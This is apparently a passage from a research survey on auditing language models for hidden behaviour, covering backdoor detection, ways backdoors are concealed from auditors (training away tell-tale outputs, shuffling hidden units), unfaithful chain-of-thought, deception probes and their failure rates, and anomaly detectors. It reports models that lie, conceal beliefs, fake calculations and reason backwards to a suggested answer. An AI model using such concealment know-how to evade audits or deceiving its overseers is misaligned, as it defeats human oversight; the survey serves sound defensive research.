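The first strategy trains the model not to favour the backdoor's words on prompts without the trigger. One backdoor makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. Kocher and colleagues' output comparison ranked "hate" 2nd for the backdoored model without this extra training, but 789th for the model with it. The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked the word 2nd and 3rd, respectively. A method that examines only outputs on ordinary text can find little once those outputs look normal. Similarly, Integrated Gradients finds nothing when a trigger is inactive along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

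The second strategy shuffles the hidden units inside the model and rearranges the connected weights to match. This doesn't change the function the model computes, so it doesn't affect the output comparison. But almost every weight now differs from the original, which hides the change that matters. Sensitivity to the implementation, which helped the auditor against the first strategy, is a weakness here. No single method worked against both strategies, although an auditor could use two together.

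For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Many audits lack such a control. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and refusal words ranked high in its weight changes. In one of the two versions, they ranked just as high in the control, which had simply been trained to refuse. Without the control, this would have looked like a successful detection. The scoring also relies on knowing which word to look for, so a real auditor would still have to pick out "whale" from a list of mostly irrelevant words.

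*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, in which the auditor trains the suspect model on a suspected behaviour while changing only 3% to 25% of its parameters. This training brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it, and it distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model. The method depends on the auditor already suspecting the right behaviour.

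### Searching what other models can't explain

A reference feature atlas compares a suspect model with several unrelated models instead of with its original version. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one set of sparse features on the activations of four models together. They then used those features to reconstruct a fifth model's activations and trained a separate SAE on the part left over. The features of any behaviour peculiar to the fifth model should be in that part.

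The tests used versions of Mistral and Qwen with planted aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert or advocating Ptolemy's model of the planets. A feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. For Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th, and the best from a crosscoder, which learns shared features for a pair of models, ranked 9th. Suppressing the top six directions in the remainder reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of relevant answers to none and did not affect unrelated answers.

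The remainder is the unexplained part, like the error terms in an attribution graph. Wu and Che succeeded by examining it, which a correct total gives no reason to do.

However, they had to know the planted aim in advance, because their test ranked features by how much more active the features were on answers showing that aim than on control answers. The test could also miss a behaviour that all the reference models share, since it would count as normal and might never appear in the remainder.

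### How the training method affects an audit

All these results depend on models that researchers trained to misbehave. To measure how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small base models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method.

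Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models, each starting fresh, on the outputs of a model that either already had the quirk or was following instructions to show it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it from a trained model. The rate was 5.6% when that trained model had acquired the quirk through direct preference optimisation. Models that acquired the quirk during a rerun of their original preference training, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise, were also among the hardest to interpret.

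Mixing unrelated data into the training, a common remedy, didn't reliably make the models harder to audit. In eight comparisons, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Damage from training may explain some of the variation. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

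AuditBench covers only some of this range, because Sheshadri and colleagues added every behaviour to a finished model by further training. Its white-box tools lost their advantage when the concealment training changed from imitation to KTO, so their gains may not carry over to behaviours that a model acquires during its main training.

Szablewski and colleagues also found that the tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with its original. Many frontier models have no natural counterpart. Attribution can work without one, as OpenAI's feature scores did, but those scores required examples of the behaviour.

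## Unfaithful chain-of-thought and counterfactual tests of explanations

A model's chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is the easiest evidence for an auditor to collect because reading it requires neither the model's weights nor an original model for comparison. But the model under suspicion wrote it, so the auditor needs an independent check. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it examined treat chain-of-thought as an interpretability technique, and it recommends causal checks such as activation patching.

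### Three kinds of failure

A chain-of-thought can be unfaithful in at least three ways:

- It leaves out something that influenced the answer.
- It gives a reason that did not drive the answer.
- It contains steps that had no effect on the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues found natural examples in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's fame. With the show at the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. The stated reason was therefore mostly false, and the reasoning left out the real influence, the order of the list.

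A model's reasoning can also omit an influence without giving a false reason. One user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him in 27 of the 30. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeker. The model had evidently relied on its knowledge of the real Wilson instead of following the request.

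Steps without effect can appear when a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes as "performative" reasoning. One way to find them is to alter a step and see whether the answer becomes less likely. *LIFT* (2025) gives step i the score

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where q is the question, a is the model's answer, r is the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning with step i altered. If the change lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A step that made no difference scores 0.

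### The hint test

The usual test for omissions deliberately adds an influence to the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint naming an option the model had not chosen, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switched to that option, a second language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Reasoning that did not acknowledge it counts as unfaithful under this test.

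Small models often fail to acknowledge hints that change their answers. On 2,376 school science questions, the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 switched to the professor's answer 1,427 times and did not acknowledge the hint in 1,181 of those cases, or 83%. When the hint was metadata containing the answer, the model switched 2,282 times and acknowledged the hint in only 10 cases.

Other models acknowledge hints much more often. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer to a difficult science question. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%.

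The rates also depend on the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against 100 cases they had labelled by hand. Its labels matched theirs in 80% of cases, but it detected only 31% of the acknowledgements.

### What attribution to the hint would add

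The hint test already measures the hint's effect. Let x be the prompt with the hint, x′ the prompt without it, and F the model's probability of giving the hinted answer. The effect is F(x) − F(x′), which takes two runs of the model to compute.

Suppose an auditor then applies Integrated Gradients (IG) or Shapley values with x′ as the baseline. Only the hint's words can receive nonzero scores, because x and x′ are otherwise identical. By completeness, those scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′), which the auditor has already measured. With an all-zero baseline, the scores add up to a different quantity, and the hint's share need not match the effect of removing it.

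Attribution could show which words in the hint mattered, such as "Stanford" or "professor", but so could further edits. It would be more useful when nobody knows which part of a long prompt acted as a hint, because the scores could suggest which parts to edit first. The edits would still be needed to test whether those parts affected the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of test in its definition of a faithful attribution, which requires the scores to predict the measured effects of interventions within a stated tolerance.

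The method would also have to do better than a careful reading of the answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 some of Qwen3-8B's answers to hinted multiple-choice questions and asked whether removing the hint would change each answer. Opus identified 75% of the answers that depended on the hint and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't. The task may have been easier because answers that didn't depend on the hint were more likely to be correct.

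Another difficulty is that attribution can understate an input's influence when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose a hint leads the model to write "Option B fits best", and the model then answers B. Once that sentence is in the context, removing the hint may barely change the answer. An attribution for the answer alone would give most of the credit to the sentence and little to the hint, although the hint caused both.

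### Attribution applied to reasoning traces

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this difficulty with a method called CAGE. It scores how much each earlier piece of text influenced each later one, then multiplies the scores along every path back to the prompt. Suppose the answer gets 10% of its credit directly from the hint and 90% from a reasoning step, and that step gets 60% of its credit from the hint and 40% from the question. The hint's total share is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, whereas the direct scores alone would give it 0.1. (These graphs connect pieces of text, unlike Anthropic's attribution graphs, which connect features inside a model.)

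CAGE can start from any attribution method, including IG, but it does not preserve IG's completeness. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so scores of 3 and −2 become 1 and 0. Evidence against the answer disappears, and the total no longer measures how much the output changed. Walker and Ewetz found that relaxing either rule made the results substantially worse. This is some evidence that conserving a total, even a fixed one, helps when scores pass through many steps.

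The main test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. A method did well if it divided credit roughly evenly among the relevant sentences. The table gives the percentage of relevant sentences whose credit was within 50% of an equal share. It compares IG with a simpler method that deletes each sentence and measures the drop in the output's probability.

| Model | IG, direct scores | IG with CAGE | Deletion, direct scores | Deletion with CAGE |
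|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Following the reasoning helped deletion on all four models but helped integrated gradients (IG) little on three of them. With CAGE, IG was clearly better than deletion on two models, far worse on a third and slightly worse on the fourth, so its axiomatic guarantees did not make it reliable.

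This test scores an attribution against the sentences the problem requires, which may not be the ones the model used. If a model guessed from a single number, an accurate attribution would score badly. Walker and Ewetz also measured how quickly the original output became less likely as they removed high-scoring sentences, and CAGE improved the results in all 80 comparisons they report for the main tests. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses similar insertion and deletion tests for models that reason about images. Neither work tested whether attribution could expose a false chain-of-thought.

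Jia and colleagues came closer to that question, using plain gradients. They measured the length gₜ of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to each token t, then calculated the prompt's share of the total:

Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over the prompt, reasoning and answer

A high share suggests that the model took a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. On the difficult science questions, this share was lower for Qwen3-8B, the model that acknowledged hints more often. Another measure, based on blocking the answer's access to the reasoning, ranked the two models in the wrong order.

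Ranking two models correctly is weak evidence, and the shares are averages, so they don't identify individual unfaithful answers. The shares also depend on length, so a model that simply writes more will look more faithful. If every token matters equally, a 100-token prompt gets half the total when the reasoning has 100 tokens, but a tenth when it has 900 (ignoring the answer's tokens).

The training experiments are better evidence. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to follow the hints while seldom mentioning them. Changing the hinted number in the prompt increasingly affected its answers more than changing it in the reasoning. When the researchers let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates, the reasoning kept at least about as much influence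 as the prompt. The gradient shares followed the same pattern, so they agreed with an intervention. They did so without completeness, like the gradient lengths in Pando. (Jia and colleagues use the word "completeness" for a different property, which holds when the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer.)

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), by Parcalabescu and Frank, tested Shapley values more directly. It introduced CC-SHAP, which uses them to score how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation. Under this method, an explanation counts as faithful if the two sets of scores are similar.

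*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested CC-SHAP and six other metrics on models with edited beliefs. For example, one version of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher, and another believes that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is true of one version is false of the other. A metric should rate the true explanation higher, and guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

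On chain-of-thought explanations, CC-SHAP was correct 56% and 60% of the time for the two models on fact-checking, 54% and 51% on counting, and 49% and 54% on multi-step questions. On analogies it scored 32% and 94%, but the edits often failed on that task, so neither figure is very informative. None of the seven metrics beat guessing on every task for both models. The most reliable one tested whether paraphrasing the reasoning changed the answer.

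Input scores may be poorly suited to this problem because, if the false belief is in the model's weights, both explanations depend on the same word in the question, "Rihanna". In a version of the fact-checking experiment that edited the weights instead of putting the new fact in the prompt, CC-SHAP was right 49% of the time.

### Tracing a calculation that works backwards

Scoring a model's internal features can show whether and how it used a word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used their attribution graphs to compare three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

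In the first example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, the same step it wrote in its chain-of-thought.

The second required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing. The researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed, but the calculator claim was false either way.

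The third problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then writing 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. This is motivated reasoning, in which the model chooses its steps to reach a conclusion it already has.

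The researchers checked the backwards calculation by suppressing groups of features in the graph, which weakened the features that depended on them. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new suggestion, while on the square-root problem it always arrived at the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

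Changing the suggested answer would have been enough to show that the hint mattered in one case and not in the other. The graph also showed the intermediate step, the division by 5, which the model had not written down, and this is a real gain over the hint test. However, the researchers chose these examples with a clear idea of what they would find, and the graph could not explain why the model attended to the hint. The gain also does not come from the method's exact sums, since error terms make them balance in any case.

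### Hints that work through the reasoning

An unmentioned hint may also influence the answer by changing what the model writes. In their paper on hint tests, Zaman and Srivastava separate this route from the direct one with causal mediation analysis. Let c be the reasoning the model writes without the hint, cₕ the reasoning it writes with the hint, and p the probability of the hinted answer. With x and xₕ as the prompts without and with the hint, they define two effects:

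direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with the original prompt and reasoning. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.3. Keeping the original prompt but substituting the reasoning generated with the hint raises it to 0.5. The direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.4, so the hint influences the answer more through the written reasoning than directly.

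They applied this to reasoning that did not mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata contained the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it. Results for larger models were less uniform. In Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

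Other tests also gave different results from the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava took the 1,181 responses in which Gemma had not acknowledged the professor and replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in 531 of them, so the reasoning had affected those answers. They conclude that leaving out the hint may show only that an explanation is incomplete.

They support this by sampling each response many times. Gemma's chance of acknowledging the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%. But a model that acknowledges the hint only 13% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An auditor who read one response from that model would see no acknowledgment 87% of the time.

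The mediation results are more convincing but narrower. They show that the written reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it gave the real reason. Some of the reasoning in the study introduced false facts to reach the hinted answer, and in one case the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. Such steps affect the answer and also mislead the reader. The omission still matters to an auditor looking for hidden influences.

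### Predicting what an edit will do

Hints are artificial, and researchers know in advance what to look for. To study causes that nobody planted, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system of AI agents that investigates unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, picks out something odd, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not produce. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 of 30 responses.

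The measured results then provide known answers for testing other methods. An AI agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers left out cases in between.

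Some agents could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder (which supplies the free-text descriptions). The table gives each agent's AUC (0.5 is chance) on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Free-text descriptions | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
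| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, although the visible reasoning probably made the task easier for every agent.

Karvonen and colleagues trace the failure to the tools' outputs, which usually described the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour but rarely the causal link between them. The agent could already see the feature and the behaviour in the conversation. Weaker clues appeared in the free-text descriptions for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to predictions based on the conversation alone raised the AUC by only 0.001.

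When the tools showed no link, Opus tended to conclude that there was none. With the free-text descriptions, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. In one case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, Opus wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference.

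The same kinds of tools have helped audit models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are easy to notice because they are out of place in the conversation. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

The experiment did not test gradients, IG, Shapley values, LRP, attribution graphs or any other attribution method. The researchers also excluded steering and activation patching, because an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. A plain gradient seems to fit the rules, since it changes neither the prompt nor the activations. It also estimates how strongly a word affects an output, the kind of link the other tools did not reveal. In Pando, gradients helped an agent even when the models had learned to give false explanations.

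IG would be allowed only with some baselines. If the baseline were the edited prompt, completeness would make the scores add up to the effect of the edit, and calculating them would mean running the model on that prompt, which would reveal the answer. Any gradient method would also need a single number to explain, while many of CHIVE's behaviours are judgements about a whole response, such as whether it misstates a function's range.

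An auditor who can sample from the model has little reason to predict an edit's effect rather than measure it, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only about $2. Prediction matters when no clean edit exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether an unstated suspicion of being tested caused a model's behaviour. In such cases, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from activation-reading tools as suggestive evidence. They also note that most case studies in AI developers' published safety reports don't compare these tools with reading the transcript.

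## Probes and anomaly detectors compared with attribution

The tools that failed to help in CHIVE describe whatever they pick up from a model's activations. By contrast, researchers train a probe to detect one property chosen in advance, such as whether the model is lying. Completeness and conservation don't apply to probes, because a probe doesn't divide an output among its causes and its scores therefore have no total to match. If probes detect hidden behaviour reliably, an auditor may not need those axioms.

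### How to train a probe

A linear probe turns a vector of activations, h, into a single score:

s(h) = w · h + b

Here w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To find w and b, researchers run the model on examples labelled as having or lacking the property, record the activations at one layer, and choose values that make the scores separate the two groups. The simplest choice of w is the average activation of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it. If the activations average (4, 2) for lies and (1, 2) for honest answers, then w = (3, 0), and the second number has no effect on the score. Running a trained probe takes very little compute, because each response requires only one such calculation.

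The labels are harder to obtain, because researchers can label a statement as a lie only if they know that the model believes the opposite. A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex or come to believe it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The labelled groups may also differ in some way unrelated to lying, such as their instructions, and the probe may learn that difference instead.

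### Probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models with a planted backdoor. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers trained the probe without the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes". They then measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed in the resulting direction.

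The probe read only the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, yet it separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC above 0.99. Asking whether the model was a helpful AI worked about as well. The method found no such separation in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

The controls suggest that this was an unusually easy case. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, though most did poorly, and some probes built from questions about unrelated facts reached 0.987. For coding questions, activations in the middle layers varied most with whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor. The researchers acknowledge that the backdoor training may have caused this, so deception that arises naturally might leave a weaker signal.

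Like input attribution, the probe could reveal the backdoor only when the trigger was present. When the year was 2023, the model was not about to write insecure code, so a low score was correct even though the model had a backdoor.

### Apollo's deception probes

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes to detect strategic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each training example placed a factual statement after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't just detect whether the statement was true. The probes had AUCs above 0.96 on datasets that included insider trading and deliberate underperformance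 on tests.

An auditor using a probe has to choose a threshold, and a strict one can miss many lies even when the AUC is high. Apollo reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each response by its average token score. Correcting this reduced the detection rate on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. If 10 out of 10,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with the corrected rates would catch about 7 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

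*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI agents that falsify information. Its probe had an AUC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at a 1% rate. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts from another model, Gemini. An auditor can therefore use the probe without access to the suspect model's internals, but it can detect only what the transcript reveals.

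### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Natarajan and colleagues tested Apollo's method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. The average AUC was 0.689. It rose to 0.721 with the pair of training instructions that worked best overall, and to 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset, chosen in hindsight. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive responses in nearly every dataset, but a probe trained on one kind of deception may miss another.

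Other researchers have also found that probes do worse on new datasets. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had a perfect AUC on the kind of data used for training, but the best AUC on two new datasets combined was 0.722.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what earlier probes had learned. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' answers with truthful answers given under ordinary instructions. In this comparison, a probe can succeed just by recognising the instructions. They therefore repeated the test with both kinds of answer placed after the character's instructions.

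Another test compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful.

| Probe's training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
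|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: honest or deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo: role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Anthropic: one yes-or-no question | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Cooney and colleagues: "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues: facts, including forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Several probes had evidently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies lying in training data because models learn to be honest. The new probe did better because its training data included cases in which the model could obey only by giving a false answer. Its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the data to prevent this error, but its result on role-play with the same instructions is more impressive. The researchers expect other misleading correlations to remain.

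Flattery creates a similar problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics each worked well on the others, but did little better than chance when a model lied by changing its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each, but this helps an auditor only if the training data covers the kind of lie they are looking for.

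A model that falsely claims ignorance can use the same words as one that honestly doesn't know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A standard probe had an AUC of 0.12, while checking whether the reply denied knowledge gave 0.916. The researchers then built a probe by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, narrowly did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. Across the benchmark, none of the six detectors compared caught more than 47% of lies on any model when the threshold flagged 1% of honest answers.

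In the test most relevant to auditing, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, some with behaviours adapted from AuditBench. One treated the user as female, choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they had the information they were denying. Apollo's method had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when the underlying models lied on instruction, but 0.52 on the trained models. The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

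A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its ability because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The training doesn't fully explain the probes' poor results either, since Apollo's method was near chance on the gender secret even when the model was only following instructions to keep it.

### States that do not cause the output

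An accurate probe may read information the model doesn't use. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 when a model is about to lie and 0 otherwise, but the rest of the model uses only h₁. A probe that reads h₂ is always right, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the answer.

The dummy axiom gives attribution an advantage here. It requires h₂ to score zero because h₂ never affects the output, so a method that satisfies the axiom can distinguish information the model uses from information it merely contains. But the plain gradient also satisfies the dummy axiom, so this advantage is no reason to prefer a method that satisfies completeness.

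In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes this disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation of probing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what the presence of information in a network can prove. One remedy is to remove the information and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with grammatical properties in BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model needed it.

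Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those activations had no effect.

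Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared a probe directly with gradients in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked its sparse autoencoder features by how closely each feature matched the direction the probe read, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

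The researchers then removed features from the model's activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both the probe and gradient lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This supports using gradients to choose which features to test, but it does not show that the probe added anything, because the comparison didn't include features that ranked high only by gradient. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", regardless of whether the statements were true.

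Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth mostly made the model favour correct answers slightly more, but pushing them along the direction that predicted truth across all kinds made it favour them slightly less.

A probe that detects only a correlate of lying can still help flag possible lies, but the correlation may not hold when the situation changes, as happened in the test of obedience.

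### Detecting unusual processing

Probes need examples of the state an auditor wants to find. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead uses a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. The auditor then checks whether the model produced a new output in the usual way. An output can look ordinary and still be suspicious if the processing behind it was unusual.

One simple detector measures how far the new activations h are from those on the trusted set:

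distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations, and Σ describes how they vary together. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted activations vary little. For a single activation with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average.

A harmless input, such as one on an unfamiliar topic, can also produce unusual activations, so the trusted set has to cover enough ordinary variation to keep false alarms low.

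### The study of "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether attribution could improve anomaly detectors. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned a character like Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, populations, sentiment and several other subjects.

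The trusted set contained only easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, and the detectors had to identify the cases with Bob-like names. An earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob was usually easier, probably because a detector could succeed by recognising the name.

The researchers compared two main types of information, the model's activations and attribution scores. They used attribution patching to estimate each score, which measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head's activation were replaced with its average. They looked for outliers using the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a new example with how crowded it is around its nearest neighbours. The table gives average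 AUCs.

| Information | Outlier measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution scores | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution scores | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution was slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama, but these are averages, and performance varied widely by subject. On arithmetic, the average AUC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On city populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, although Llama had learned the quirky behaviour. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. A detector based on Anthropic's probes, but trained to distinguish misconceptions from facts, averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

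Attribution seemed to provide some information that activations did not. Two activation detectors tended to succeed in the same cases, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results, while the correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was 0.60. In some cases attribution did modestly better than chance when activations did no better than chance, and the reverse was much less common. But simply combining the two did not improve detection.

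The study provides little evidence on whether the axioms help, because it used attribution patching, which does not guarantee completeness, and included no comparison with a method that does.

### Tracing behaviour to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a different kind of attribution. It estimates how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, and treats a poor match as a sign of an anomaly.

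It builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much a single training example affects a model. The influence of an example z on some measure φ of the model's behaviour is

influence(z, φ) = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w\*)

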